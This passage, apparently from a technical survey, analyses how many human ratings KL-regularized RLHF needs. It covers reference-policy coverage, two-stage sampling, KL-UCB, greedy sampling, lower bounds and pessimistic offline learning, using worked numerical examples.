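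For a single prompt, C_cov(π*) equals π*(best responses)/π_ref(best responses), so it cannot exceed response coverage. With many prompts it can, because C_cov(π*) depends on the worst prompt, while response coverage is an average over prompts. For example, suppose the reference policy always gives a best response to 999 of 1,000 equally likely prompts, but does so only once in a million tries for the last one. Response coverage is then about 1,001, while C_cov(π*) approaches a million for large η.

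As Zhao and colleagues note, neither D² nor local coverage implies the other, because D² concerns reward functions while local coverage concerns policies.

For the first, take a million equally likely prompts with two responses each, and let π_ref choose between the responses at random. No policy can more than double a response's probability, so both C_GL and C_ρ are at most 2. But if rewards for different prompts are unrelated, D² is two million. The learner still needs a lot of data despite the low policy ratios, because it has to learn about every prompt. A bound based on local coverage accounts for this through log N, where N is the number of candidate reward functions. Ji and colleagues calculate that, with no restriction on the rewards, log N grows in proportion to the number of prompts times the number of responses.

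The second example, from Zhao and colleagues' 2025 paper, shows the reverse. There are three responses, and the third one's reward is known to be the sum of the other two. Let π_ref give the third response a probability of one in a million and split the rest equally. If the estimates for the first two are off by δ₁ and δ₂, the squared error on the third is (δ₁ + δ₂)², which is at most 2δ₁² + 2δ₂². The average squared error on the data is about half of δ₁² + δ₂², so D² is only about 4. Data on the first two responses is therefore enough to predict the third one's reward, even if the third never appears. But the rewards and η are chosen so that π* gives the third response a probability of ½, which makes C_cov(π*) 500,000. C_ρ, with a radius of 2ηB, is a million.

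The version of D² averaged over π* can also be much smaller or much larger than C_cov(π*). In the tabular case, it is at most C_cov(π*) times the number of prompts and responses, and Ji and colleagues show that it can come close to this bound. In their construction, many equally good responses share a small total probability under π_ref. Each has the same ratio π*(a)/π_ref(a), so C_cov(π*) does not depend on how many there are, but the tabular sum counts each one separately, including different wordings of the same answer if the learner treats them as separate responses.

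### Linear rewards and optimal designs

With linear rewards, D² has an explicit form. Suppose R(x, a) = θ·φ(x, a), where φ is a known vector of d features, and let Σ be the average of φφᵀ over the data. If two candidates have parameters that differ by v, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

(v·φ)² ≤ (vᵀΣv) × (φᵀΣ⁻¹φ).

The factor vᵀΣv is the average squared difference on the data, so D² is at most the largest value of φᵀΣ⁻¹φ. This quantity is large when a response's features point in a direction that is rare in the data.

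Its average over the data is always d, because the average of φᵀΣ⁻¹φ is the trace of Σ⁻¹Σ. Its maximum therefore cannot be less than d for any sampling distribution, as *Combinatorial Pure Exploration with Full-Bandit or Partial Linear Feedback* (2020) notes. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that some distribution, called a G-optimal design, achieves a maximum of exactly d. The version of their theorem in *Minimax Optimal Fixed-Budget Best Arm Identification in Linear Bandits* (2021) adds that the design needs at most d(d + 1)/2 different options. With 1,000 features, about 500,000 well-chosen responses would be enough, however many responses are possible.

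A similar result holds for comparisons. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) adds a constant to the feature vector and applies the same theorem to the responses for each prompt. The maximum is then d + 1. The constant contributes 1, which leaves d for the features after subtracting their average.

Zhao and colleagues conclude from the theorem that some reference policy achieves D² of order d. This result concerns the best possible sampling distribution, and a pretrained model may be nothing like it. The running example fits the linear framework if each response has its own feature, so that d = 4. The quantity φᵀΣ⁻¹φ is then 1/π_ref(a). Its average under π_ref is necessarily 4, but its maximum is 1,000. The G-optimal design, which is uniform here, would lower the maximum to 4. Pretraining aims to match the probabilities of text, so a response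 can be rare in the model's output even if the learner badly needs to see its features.

The theorem also assumes that we can choose every input to φ, including the prompt, but in RLHF a policy chooses only the responses. Suppose there are two prompts, one of which arrives once in a million rounds, with two responses each and a separate feature for each prompt-response pair. Then d is 4, but D² is at least two million under any policy. So concluding that some policy achieves order d requires a single prompt or some further condition on how the prompts share features.

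Even where a good design exists, it might make a poor reference policy, because the penalty pulls the learner toward π_ref and a distribution spread over unusual features could produce mostly bad text. A developer could instead use the design only to collect ratings and keep the pretrained model as π_ref in the penalty. The ratings would then cover the features well, but the developer would first have to find the right responses among all those the model could write.

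## How does two-stage sampling turn coverage into a fast rate?

Zhao et al. (2024, published at NeurIPS 2025) address the mismatch between the reference policy's responses and the final policy's by collecting ratings in two batches. The first batch rates responses from the reference policy and only has to be large enough for a rough estimate of the reward. The second rates responses from the policy derived from that estimate and makes the estimate more precise.

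### The algorithm

1. The learner draws m prompts, samples one response to each from π_ref, and gets a rating for every response.
2. It fits a reward function R̂₀ to these ratings by least squares and forms the intermediate policy π̂₀, proportional to π_ref exp(ηR̂₀).
3. It draws n new prompts, samples one response to each from π̂₀, and gets ratings for these too.
4. It fits a new reward function R̂ to all m + n ratings and outputs the policy π̂, proportional to π_ref exp(ηR̂).

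The learner doesn't estimate its uncertainty or add a bonus for uncertain responses. It changes its policy only once while collecting data, so human raters can work through a large batch while the model stays fixed. Zhao and colleagues contrast this with hybrid methods, which start from an existing dataset and continue online. Those methods need a number of online rounds proportional to A, the number of possible responses.

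The theory assumes that the learner can sample exactly from π̂₀. If estimated rewards are at most 1, one way to do this is rejection sampling, which draws responses from π_ref and keeps each with probability exp(η(R̂₀ − 1)). In the running example at η = 5, it would keep about one draw in 106 if the reward estimate were accurate. The discarded draws need no ratings, so they are not counted in the theorem, but a developer would still have to generate them.

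Suppose there are N candidate reward functions with values between 0 and 1, and let D² be the reward-level coverage coefficient from the previous section. The theorem shows that if m is of order η²D² log N and n is of order (η/ε) log N, then with high probability the final policy is within order ε of π*.

### Why the coverage term is added

The proof has three steps. The first uses the ratings from π_ref to bound the reward error on every response that π_ref can produce. Let λ = log(2N/δ), where δ is a small failure probability. After m ratings, the average squared error of R̂₀ under π_ref is at most about 43λ/m, and by the definition of D² the squared error on any single response is at most D² times as large. Zhao and colleagues take m = 128η²D²λ, which brings the squared error on each response below 1/η², so R̂₀ is within 1/η of the true reward. The same holds for R̂, because the final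 fit includes the first batch.

A reward error of 1/η is small enough because the reward enters the policy through exp(ηR), so the error changes a response's weight by at most a factor of e.

The second step compares two policies. By the lemma derived earlier, the final loss is at most η times the average squared error of R̂ under a policy π_γ, whose reward function lies between R and R̂. That function and R̂₀ are both within 1/η of R, so they differ from each other by at most 2/η. The unnormalized weights of π_γ and π̂₀ therefore differ by a factor of at most e², and so do their normalizing sums. Together these give

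π_γ(a)/π̂₀(a) ≤ e⁴ ≈ 55

for every response. Neither η nor D² appears in this limit.

The third step uses the second batch. Its n responses come from π̂₀, so the average squared error of R̂ under π̂₀ is at most about 43λ/n. Moving from π̂₀ to π_γ costs at most the factor e⁴:

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ η E_π_γ[(R̂ − R)²] ≤ e⁴η E_π̂₀[(R̂ − R)²] ≤ 43e⁴ηλ/n.

Setting the right side equal to ε gives n of order (η/ε) log N.

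The final fit has to include the data from the first batch. A reward function fitted to the second batch alone could greatly overestimate some response that π̂₀ almost never gives, and the final policy would then give that response often.

Coverage therefore affects only the number of ratings needed to reach a fixed accuracy of 1/η, and that number doesn't depend on ε. With one batch from π_ref, the same lemma gives a loss of at most 43ηD²λ/m, and the learner needs on the order of ηD² log N/ε ratings. Each improvement in ε then takes D² times as many ratings as it would with data from π̂₀. For greedy algorithms that skip the first batch, Wang and colleagues have to allow for the largest possible ratio between two tilted policies, so their bound contains e^(2η), which is about 22,000 at η = 5, where the two-stage proof has 55.

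The theorem applies only to the final policy and doesn't directly bound regret, because the learner plays the same imperfect π̂₀ throughout the second batch. Under the same assumption, the learner would get logarithmic regret if, after the first batch, it refit its policy each time the number of ratings doubled. All the fitted policies stay within a factor of e⁴ of one another, so after k ratings the loss per round is of order (η log N)/k. Each doubling then adds regret of order η log N, and T rounds contain about log₂ T doublings. The total regret is of order η log N log T, plus at most η²D² log N for the first batch.

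### How many ratings this takes

In the running example, η = 5 and D² = 1,000. Suppose the learner knows that each of the four rewards takes one of 32 values, which makes N = 32⁴, about a million, and log N = 13.9. Ignoring constants, the counts are:

| ε | First batch | Second batch | Total | One batch from π_ref |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 347,000 | 2,300 | 349,000 | 2.3 million |
| 0.01 | 347,000 | 6,900 | 354,000 | 6.9 million |
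| 0.001 | 347,000 | 69,000 | 416,000 | 69 million |
| 0.0002 | 347,000 | 347,000 | 693,000 | 347 million |
| 0.00001 | 347,000 | 6.9 million | 7.3 million | 6.9 billion |

The two batches are the same size when η²D² = η/ε, which means ε = 1/(ηD²), or 0.0002 in this example. For larger ε, the coverage term η²D² dominates, so the total sample size hardly depends on ε. The 1/ε rate appears only when ε is below 0.0002, and few applications would need that accuracy, since the untrained reference policy loses only 0.044.

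The last column uses D² alone. The automatic limit on likelihood ratios, which is 129 in this example, lowers the values in that column by a factor of nearly eight. The single-batch guarantee is then better for ε above about 0.026.

The constants in the proof make the counts much larger. With a 5% chance of failure, the first batch needs 61 million ratings, and the second needs 22 million to guarantee a loss of at most 0.01. The two batches are the same size at ε = 0.0037 instead of 0.0002. Researchers seldom try to make the constants tight in proofs of this kind, so these figures are a poor guide to how many ratings the algorithm would need in practice.

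Collecting the first batch from the uniform design described earlier, where D² = 4, would reduce it to about 1,400 ratings, again ignoring constants.

### Coverage of policies gives a product

Zhao and colleagues also analyze the algorithm under local coverage, C_ρ, with a radius of 2ηB. The algorithm then needs on the order of C_ρη log N/ε ratings for a fixed reward range, so coverage multiplies the 1/ε term. This improves on the C_ρ²/ε² they derive from Song and colleagues' analysis when η is well below C_ρ/ε.

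The proof of this result bounds the loss of the intermediate policy, so it does not use the second batch. Local coverage limits the average error under every nearby policy, but the argument for an additive term requires a small error on each prompt and response. The average error over many prompts can be small even if the estimate is badly wrong on one of them. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether an additive bound is possible under local or global coverage.

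Either bound can be the lower one. In the earlier case of a million unrelated prompts with two equally likely responses each, D² is two million and C_ρ is at most 2. With η = 5 and the common factor log N left out, the additive bound is 50 million + 5/ε and the multiplicative bound is 10/ε. The additive bound is lower only when ε is below one ten-millionth, and then by at most a factor of two. In the other earlier case, where a rare response's reward is the sum of two common ones, D² is about 4 and C_ρ is a million, so the additive bound is far lower.

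Later papers often describe the assumption in terms of policies. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Nearly Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits under Single-Policy Concentrability*, say that the existing 1/ε bounds need "all-policy concentrability", and the comparison table in the 2025 online paper by Zhao and colleagues gives the coverage term as η²C_GL². The policy-based description isn't equivalent to the original assumption. In the running example, C_GL² is a million while D² is 1,000, so the restated term is a thousand times too large. With the million unrelated prompts, C_GL² is 4 while D² is two million, so the restated bound is far stronger than the one the theorem proves.

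### What no algorithm can beat

The matching lower bound says that for η > 4 and ε < 1/256, some problem requires every algorithm to collect at least on the order of

min( η log N/ε, log N/ε² )

ratings. The hard problem has M equally likely prompts with two responses each, and π_ref chooses between them evenly. One response has an average reward of ½ and the other ½ + c, with each rating either 0 or 1. Any combination of better responses is possible, so N = 2^M and log N is about 0.69M.

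A learner with T ratings sees each prompt about T/M times, and it needs about 1/c² ratings of a prompt to tell which response is better. If it can't tell, its best option is to choose evenly, which loses about ηc²/8 on that prompt when ηc is small. Zhao and colleagues set c = 8√(ε/η), which makes this loss 8ε. The learner must therefore identify the better response on most prompts, and they show that this takes at least ηM/(2048ε) ratings. When ε is above 1/(64η), they choose c = 64ε instead. The penalty is then too weak to soften the choice between the two responses, so the loss grows in proportion to c and the required number of ratings scales as M/ε².

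No policy in this problem makes a response more than twice as likely as π_ref does. Therefore, neither a better reference policy nor cleverer exploration can remove the η log N/ε term. The result also rules out a 1/ε rate when ε is much larger than 1/η.

The lower bound doesn't show that the coverage term is necessary, because it has no separate term of order η²D² log N, although D² equals M in the hard problem. In the abstract of the NeurIPS version, Zhao and colleagues claim "matching lower bounds", and the upper and lower bounds do match, up to constants, once ε is below about 1/(ηD²). At ε = 1/η they differ by a factor of about D². Other algorithms might do better between these two values of ε, which are 0.0002 and 0.2 in the running example.

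### Comparisons and the factor e^B

For comparison feedback, the learner draws two responses to each prompt, both from π_ref in the first batch and both from π̂₀ in the second. It fits rewards by maximum likelihood, choosing the reward function that makes the observed preferences most probable. The proof's three steps still work, but both batches grow by the factor e^B mentioned earlier, where B is the largest possible reward.

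The factor e^B comes from the Bradley–Terry curve. If one response beats another with probability p, a comparison carries information about their reward gap in proportion to p(1 − p). This is 0.25 for an even match, 0.20 for a gap of 1, and 0.000045 for a gap of 10. In the worst case it is about e^−B, so the learner needs about e^B times as many comparisons. The printed proof's conversion of reward gaps to win probabilities would give e^(2B), but bounding the preceding step directly gives e^B up to a constant.

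e^B is also the odds that raters prefer the best response to the worst when their rewards differ by B. If they prefer it 99% of the time, the factor is 99, and at 99.99% it is about 10,000. A developer can't remove this factor by dividing all the rewards by B, because in this model the size of a reward gap represents how consistently raters choose one response over the other. The factor is therefore especially large for questions with a single correct answer.

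Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, replace the exponential with a polynomial. They argue that much of the problem comes from comparing each new response with one from a weak, fixed policy. The new response nearly always wins, even when it is far from the best, so the comparison gives little information about how to improve it. Their algorithm, SE-POPO, runs in intervals. It compares the learner's responses with those of a fixed opponent policy during each interval, then uses the learner's final policy as the next opponent. Even with a weak opponent, the learner can improve its reward by a constant amount, so after about B intervals the opponent is good enough for comparisons to be informative.

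The resulting sample count is of order dB⁷ log N/ε², where d is the number of features in a linear model of the preferences. This result is for plain reward and has the slower 1/ε² rate. Ignoring all other factors, B⁷ is also larger than e^B for B between about 1.2 and 21.5. At B = 10, B⁷ is ten million and e^B is about 22,000. Above that range B⁷ is smaller, but raters would then have to prefer the best response to the worst at odds of more than two billion to one.

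Chen and colleagues also tested the choice of opponent on a language model with 8 billion parameters. They trained it by direct preference optimization, which fits the policy to comparisons without a separate reward model. After two iterations, the win rate against the initial model was 87% whether the second response came from the current policy or the initial one. The average reward was higher with the current policy (−3.35) than with the initial one (−4.09), which supports their explanation. The full algorithm, SE-POPO, made less difference. After three iterations on prompts similar to the training prompts, its win rate was 73.3%, compared with 72.4% for ordinary iterative training.

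The two-stage algorithm already takes both second-batch responses from the improved policy, but its proof applies the worst-case information to every pair, so e^B remains in both batch sizes. Other KL-regularized bounds don't show the dependence on B because they limit rewards to the range from 0 to 1. In Wu and colleagues' bound for greedy sampling, the factor appears as the "+1" in exp(2η + 1). Wang and colleagues use the same reward range.

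### The experiment and the later criticism

Zhao and colleagues tested the algorithm on synthetic data. Prompts were random points on the unit sphere in ten dimensions, and each had five possible responses. Each response had its own hidden vector of norm 5, and its reward was the inner product of that vector with the prompt. The reference policy chose among the responses uniformly. Over ten repetitions, drawing equal batches from π_ref and π̂₀ gave a much smaller loss than drawing the same total number of samples from π_ref alone. In a second test, changing η strongly affected the number of samples needed, as the theory predicts.

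These tests support using data from an intermediate policy, but they make coverage easy. With five responses and ten dimensions, the reward has 50 parameters, and uniform sampling gives a D² of at most 50, which is the lowest the bound for linear rewards can be with 50 features. No policy can make a response more than five times as likely as the reference policy does, so the tests don't show what happens when good responses are rare.

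The 2024 paper cites two observations as evidence that real reference policies have good coverage. Picking the best of several samples from a reference model can compete with a well-tuned reinforcement learning algorithm on open-ended conversation, and reference models can solve most problems in some mathematics tests given several attempts. Both observations concern how often the model gives a good response. But D² also depends on bad and bizarre responses, because the first batch must determine the reward to within 1/η on everything the model could write.

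In 2025 Zhao and the same three coauthors, joined by Wei Xiong, wrote that their earlier result relies on "a relatively strong coverage assumption", which they called "not compatible with the practical applications of RLHF". With unrestricted rewards, D², like C_GL, is at least the number of possible responses. For a language model, D² can therefore be small enough to be useful only if the reward class has structure. The 2025 paper replaces the coverage assumption with a different measure of that structure.

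## Is coverage needed for logarithmic regret?

In 2025 Zhao and colleagues proved logarithmic regret with no assumption about the reference policy's coverage of other policies. Their algorithm, KL-UCB (UCB stands for "upper confidence bound"), adds a bonus to the estimated reward of responses whose estimates are uncertain, so it tries them more often than it would based on the estimates alone. Later that year Wu and colleagues showed that the bonus is unnecessary, although the regret bound without it is larger by an amount that depends on η. In 2026 Ji and colleagues determined how much regret is unavoidable with one prompt and K possible responses.

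### Optimism in KL-UCB

After each round, KL-UCB fits a reward function R̂ to all the ratings so far by least squares. It then plays the policy proportional to

π_ref(a|x) exp(η(R̂(x, a) + b(x, a))),

where b is the bonus. The bonus is βU(x, a) or 1, whichever is smaller. Here β² is of order log(NT) for N candidate reward functions, and U is the largest value of

|R₁(x, a) − R₂(x, a)| / √(λ + Σᵢ (R₁(xᵢ, aᵢ) − R₂(xᵢ, aᵢ))²)

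over pairs of candidates that still fit the ratings, with the sum over all past rounds and λ a constant. U is large when two candidates that nearly agree on everything so far can still disagree about this response. If each response has its own unrelated reward, U falls like 1/√n after n ratings of that response. Adding the same constant to every reward leaves the policy unchanged, so the bonus matters only once the learner knows some responses better than others.

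With high probability, R̂ + b is at least the true reward R for every prompt and response. This turns out to be what removes the need for coverage. Write δ = R̂ + b − R for the error of the raised estimate. The squared-error lemma bounds the loss by η times the average of δ² under π_γ, a policy somewhere between π* and the learner's own. The learner never samples from π_γ, and the 2024 proof needed coverage to get from the sampled responses to that policy. But as γ rises from 0 to 1, the average of δ² under π_γ changes at the rate

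η Cov_π_γ(δ², δ).

If δ is never negative, δ² and δ rise and fall together, so the covariance cannot be negative. The average is therefore largest at γ = 1, which is the learner's own policy π̂:

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ η E_π̂[δ²].

In their proof outline, Zhao and colleagues claim a similar monotonicity for each response separately. Monotonicity can fail for an individual response, but the inequality requires it only for the sum over responses.

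The running example shows why the sign matters. Suppose that at η = 5 the learner knows the rewards of A, B and C but estimates D's reward at 0 instead of 1. It produces D only 0.08% of the time. Its loss is 0.021 per round, but η times the squared error under its own policy is only 0.004, so the inequality fails. An optimistic learner with no ratings of D would add a bonus of 1 to D's estimated reward, produce D about 11% of the time and soon have a good estimate.

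It remains to add up the squared errors. Since δ is at most 2b, the regret is at most 4η times the sum of the average squared bonuses, and the eluder dimension limits that sum. Zhao and colleagues define the eluder dimension d as the largest value that the sum of min(1, U²) can reach over T rounds, for any sequence of prompts and responses. Unlike the original measure, theirs also takes into account how large each surprise is. The regret is then of order

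η d log(NT).

With p reward features, d is of order p log T. Zhao and colleagues also write the bound as η · d · log N · log T, where d no longer includes the factor of log T.

π_ref appears nowhere in this bound. To bring the average loss down to 0.01 in the running example, ignoring constants and using the earlier 32⁴ candidates, KL-UCB needs about 690,000 rounds. The two-stage algorithm needs 354,000 ratings. If D's reference probability were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the two-stage count would rise to about 350 million, while the KL-UCB count would stay the same. With good coverage, however, KL-UCB has the weaker guarantee for small ε, because its 1/ε term carries the extra factor d.

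The eluder dimension can also be large when coverage is excellent. In the earlier example of a million unrelated prompts, each with two equally likely responses, we can learn nothing about a new prompt–response pair from previous ones. If λ is at most 1, d can equal T for the first two million rounds, so the bound is useless until then.

Zhao and colleagues extend the method to problems with H steps, in which each action affects what comes next. Their proof replaces the optimal policy with the learner's policy one step at a time, and each replacement adds no more regret than a single-step problem would. The regret is of order ηH²d, up to logarithms, where d is summed over the steps. The function class must also contain the result of working backwards one step from any value function in it. This condition is much stronger than realizability.

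### Greedy sampling without a bonus

In each round, the algorithm of Wu and colleagues draws one response from the learner's current policy and one from π_ref, and a rater compares them. The learner fits a model to the comparisons by maximum likelihood and plays the policy that would be optimal if the fitted model were correct. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this policy is the closed-form solution for the estimated rewards, and under general preferences it is the equilibrium of the estimated game.

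The limit on likelihood ratios prevents one unlucky rating from making this fail permanently, as it could in an ordinary bandit. The learner's policy and π_γ both stay within a factor of e^η of π_ref, so the average squared error under one is at most e^(2η) times the error under the other, whether the estimate is too high or too low. With η = 5, even the worst possible estimates would still give D a probability of about one in 148,000.

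The main theorems of Wu and colleagues give regret of order e^η d log(NT) for both kinds of comparison, where d is an eluder dimension suited to comparisons. The authors say that these statements focus on the dependence on T. The proofs in the appendix have much larger factors:

| Factor multiplying d log(NT) | η = 1 | η = 3 | η = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| e^η, as in the main theorems | 2.7 | 20 | 148 |
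| Bradley–Terry proof: 4ηe^(2η+1) | 80 | 13,000 | 1.2 million |
| General-preference proof: 4ηe^(3η)(4η²e^(6η) + 1) | 130,000 | 2.3 × 10¹⁴ | 7 × 10²² |

The printed Bradley–Terry factor is also too small. One line of the proof uses 2e to convert squared gaps in win probability into squared gaps in reward, but the stated argument gives (2e)². Correcting this multiplies the result by about 5 but does not change how it depends on η.

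Much of the general-preference factor comes from the proof, not the algorithm. In September 2026 Wang and colleagues analyzed the same algorithm and reduced the factor to order ηe^η, which is about 740 at η = 5. In this setting an opponent can exploit the learner's policy, so the learner's regret depends on the best reply to that policy. Wu and colleagues bound the distance between the learner's policy and the best reply through a chain of inequalities, each adding powers of e^η. Wang and colleagues write the regret directly in terms of the KL divergence between the two policies and use the curvature of the penalty to control it.

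They also remove the eluder dimension, with a short argument that works for ratings too. After t − 1 rounds, the squared errors of the current estimate, averaged under each past policy and added up, come to at most 72 log(2NT³/δ₀), where δ₀ is the allowed failure probability. Every past policy covers π_γ to within a factor of e^(2η). The squared error under π_γ is therefore at most

72e^(2η) log(2NT³/δ₀) / (t − 1),

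and summing over t gives regret of order ηe^(2η) log T log(NT). The same bound holds for Bradley–Terry comparisons, and for general preferences e^(3η) replaces e^(2η). The argument never asks whether a new response is surprising, because every earlier round has already given the relevant responses some minimum probability.

For ratings, the greedy bound is lower than the KL-UCB bound when e^(2η) log T is less than the eluder dimension. With p reward features, the two bounds cross at about η = ½ log p, ignoring constants. This is 3.5 for a thousand features and 6.9 for a million, so a thousandfold increase in the number of features only doubles the range of η that favours greedy sampling.

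### Is the exponential real?

Wu and colleagues leave open whether the exponential factor is necessary. For ratings, a simple example suggests that some exponential factor is needed. Suppose π_ref chooses evenly between two responses. One always gets a rating of 0.5, and the other gets 1 three quarters of the time and 0 otherwise, averaging 0.75. In a quarter of runs, the better response's first rating is 0. A greedy learner that uses average ratings then chooses it with probability 1/(1 + e^(η/2)). The learner takes about 13 rounds to try it again at η = 5 and about 22,000 at η = 20, and each round of waiting loses 0.25 in average rating. The wait grows like e^(η/2), so a factor of e^(2η) may be larger than necessary, but no polynomial in η would be enough.

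Comparisons avoid this problem because the second response comes from π_ref, which produces the better response half the time regardless of the learner's estimates. But the regret in both papers counts only the first response. In the running example at η = 5, a response from π_ref is worth 0.044 less than one from π*, so 100,000 of them lose about 4,400 in total. If users see both responses, the total loss therefore grows linearly in T, not logarithmically. The bound suits a developer who pays raters to compare responses during training and cares only about the resulting policy.

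Wu and colleagues tested greedy sampling with six possible responses, five-dimensional prompts and η = 1. They compared it with optimistic methods, which added a bonus of 0.3 or 0.5 times the uncertainty for Bradley–Terry preferences and picked the second response by a small tournament for general preferences. Regret grew at a similar rate with all the methods, though greedy sampling ended slightly higher. Greedy sampling also converged in further runs at η = 2 and η = 3. The η = 1 comparison is an easy test for a method that relies on π_ref to explore, because every policy the learner could play gives each response between 1/2.7 and 2.7 times its probability under π_ref.

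Wang and colleagues tried a much wider range, from η = 0.5 to η = 2,000, on a problem with ratings, three prompts, three responses and five candidate reward functions. Over 5,000 rounds, greedy sampling had much lower regret than KL-UCB at small and moderate η, and KL-UCB was better at large η. This reversal fits the theory. The two sets of experiments differ on which method is ahead at small η, but they use different feedback, and the result probably also depends on the size of the bonus, since an optimistic learner with too large a bonus keeps trying responses it already has good reason to avoid.

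### The price of K unrelated responses

For one prompt and K responses with unrelated rewards, the eluder dimension and log N are both of order K log T, so the general KL-UCB bound becomes ηK² log² T. Ji and colleagues reduce this to ηK log² T. Their version of the algorithm estimates each response's reward by its average rating, adds a bonus of √(2 log(TK/δ₀)/n) after n ratings, and clips the total to [0, 1].

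Most of the new work is in relating the responses the learner drew to those it might have drawn. Let X be the sum over rounds of the average of 1/n under the learner's policy, where n is the number of ratings a response already has. The regret is at most a logarithmic factor times ηX. The sum of 1/n over the responses the learner actually drew is at most 4K log T. In each round, the difference between the terms of the two sums is random, at most 1 in absolute value, and zero on average.

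Freedman's inequality improves on the usual one, which allows a difference of order √T, when the variance is small, and here the variance is at most X itself. But it requires a fixed limit on the variance, and X is random. Ji and colleagues therefore apply it separately to the cases X ≤ 2, X ≤ 4, X ≤ 8 and so on up to T, a technique called peeling. There are only about log₂ T cases, so covering all of them costs little. With L = log(⌈log₂ T⌉/δ₀), the result is

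X ≤ 4K log T + 2√(XL) + (2/3)L,

which implies X ≤ 8K log T + 6L. For K = 4, a million rounds and a 5% chance of failure, this limit is about 480. The usual inequality would allow a chance difference of about 2,400 on its own.

The matching lower bound is of order

ηK log(T/(η²K)),

for η up to √(T/K). When η is fixed and T is large, this is ηK log T, so one factor of log T separates it from the upper bound. Ji and colleagues suspect that the extra factor comes from requiring the upper bound to hold with high probability in every round. Close to η = √(T/K) the logarithm in the lower bound shrinks to zero, so the formula is uninformative there. Above that value, the regret returns to order √(KT), up to logarithmic factors.

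The hard problems used to prove the lower bound all have a uniform reference policy. In the standard bandit construction, one of K options is slightly better than the rest. This construction fails under a strong penalty because the optimal policy stays close to uniform and gives the better option a probability of only about 1/K. Failing to detect a reward gap of Δ then adds about ηΔ²/K to the regret per round. With Δ = √(K/T), a gap that is still hard to detect, the total regret over T rounds is only about η, with no factor of K.

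Ji and colleagues instead make half the options uncertain, each with a reward of either ½ + Δ or ½ − Δ. After t rounds the learner has about t/K ratings per option, too few to tell which reward most of the uncertain options have when Δ = √(K/t). The mistakes add up across options to a loss of about ηΔ² = ηK/t in that round, and summing this over the rounds gives regret that grows logarithmically. The hardest Δ shrinks as t grows, but the rewards must stay fixed during the run, so they draw each uncertain reward uniformly from an interval. For each such Δ, the interval divides into pairs of values 2Δ apart, so the same family of problems is hard in every round after about η²K.

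Uniform coverage is the best possible with K responses, since it gives the global coefficient C_GL its minimum value, K. The factor K in the lower bound therefore comes from having to learn many unrelated rewards, and no improvement in the worst-case coverage would remove it. A reference policy concentrated on a few responses might well make learning easier, but a bound for the worst reference policy cannot show this.

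The four-option simulation by Ji and colleagues also used a uniform reference policy. The rewards were Δ, 2Δ, 0 and 0, and η was 5, 20, 100, 500 or infinity, where infinity gives an ordinary bandit. In theory, regret should change from square-root to logarithmic growth at about η²K rounds, which is 100 rounds for η = 5, 40,000 for η = 100 and a million for η = 500. This fits the earlier finding that growth slowed most at small η. The simulation ran for a million rounds, so at η = 500 it ended just as the benefit should begin.

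### What takes the place of coverage

Each of these results pays for the missing assumption in a different way. In the table, constants and the failure probability are left out.

| Method and analysis | Feedback | Order of the regret | In place of coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL-UCB, Zhao and colleagues | Ratings | ηd log(NT) | Eluder dimension d |
| Greedy, Wu and colleagues | Bradley–Terry comparisons | ηe^(2η) d log(NT) | d and e^(2η) |
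| Greedy, Wang and colleagues | Ratings or Bradley–Terry comparisons | ηe^(2η) log T log(NT) | e^(2η) |
| Greedy, Wang and colleagues | General preferences | ηe^(3η) log T log(NT) | e^(3η) |
| KL-UCB, Ji and colleagues | Ratings, one prompt | ηK log² T | Number of responses K |

The exponential factors are a form of coverage, which the KL penalty guarantees for any reference policy. Other penalties may not limit likelihood ratios this way, so their analysis again needs an explicit coverage assumption. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026) study any strongly convex penalty in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*. In their model, each response has p known features, and the chance that one response beats another depends on a matrix that combines the features of both. This allows cycles, in which raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The loss of a greedy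 policy is still at most proportional to the squared error in the matrix, so this quadratic relationship does not require the penalty to be the KL divergence.

Their regret bound for greedy sampling is of order ηp⁴ log² T / C_min, where C_min comes from a feature-coverage assumption and depends on the set of available responses. A greedy learner can therefore avoid exponential dependence on η when the features are varied enough. The bound can still be large, because p⁴ is 10¹² for a thousand features and a small C_min increases it further.

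For KL-regularized regret, the reference policy need not cover good responses, partly because the target policy π* depends on the reference policy. Suppose π_ref gave D, the best response in the running example, a probability of 10^−12. At η = 5, π* would give D a probability of only about 10^−10. A learner that never tried D but was otherwise optimal would incur regret of about 2 × 10^−11 per round, or 0.02 over a billion rounds.

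## How much coverage does learning from a fixed dataset need?

An online learner that overestimates a response's reward soon tries that response and gets a rating that shows the error. In offline learning, the developer has only a fixed set of rated responses that the reference policy produced earlier. In the running example, a set of 500 ratings has a 61% chance of including none for response D, but the learner must still estimate D's reward.

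Overestimating D's reward can cause a larger loss than underestimating it. Suppose η = 5 and the learner has the other three rewards right. If D's reward is 1 and the learner puts it at 0, the loss is 0.021. If D's reward is 0 and the learner puts it at 1, the policy produces D 11% of the time and the loss is 0.084. An offline learner can't collect new data to correct either mistake, so it makes sense to guard against overestimating.

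### Pessimism

A pessimistic learner subtracts a penalty from each estimated reward, larger where the estimate is less certain, so that with high probability no estimate exceeds the true reward. The KL-PCB algorithm, from Zhao and colleagues' 2025 offline paper, fits a reward function by least squares, subtracts such a penalty, and uses the closed-form policy for the resulting reward. When every response has its own unrelated reward, Ji and colleagues' version estimates each reward by the response's average rating and subtracts √(4 log(2SK/δ₀)/m), where m is the number of ratings for that response, S is the number of prompts, K is the number of responses per prompt, and δ₀ is the allowed failure probability.

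After 10,000 ratings in the running example, about ten are for D. With δ₀ = 0.05, the penalties for A to D are 0.05, 0.15, 0.47 and 1.42. If the average ratings equaled the true rewards, a learner without penalties would play π* exactly. The pessimistic learner would almost never produce D and would gain only 17% of the possible improvement over π_ref. It gives up the rest to be safe when the averages are wrong.

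The proof mirrors the one for optimism, with the sign of the error reversed. If the error δ of the penalized estimate is never positive, δ² falls as δ rises, and the average of δ² under the intermediate policy π_γ is largest at γ = 0, which is π* itself. The squared-error lemma then gives

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ η E_π*[δ²].

The data now have to cover only the optimal policy, π*. For a finite class of N reward functions, KL-PCB needs on the order of ηD²_π* log N/ε ratings, where D²_π* is the version of D² averaged over π*.

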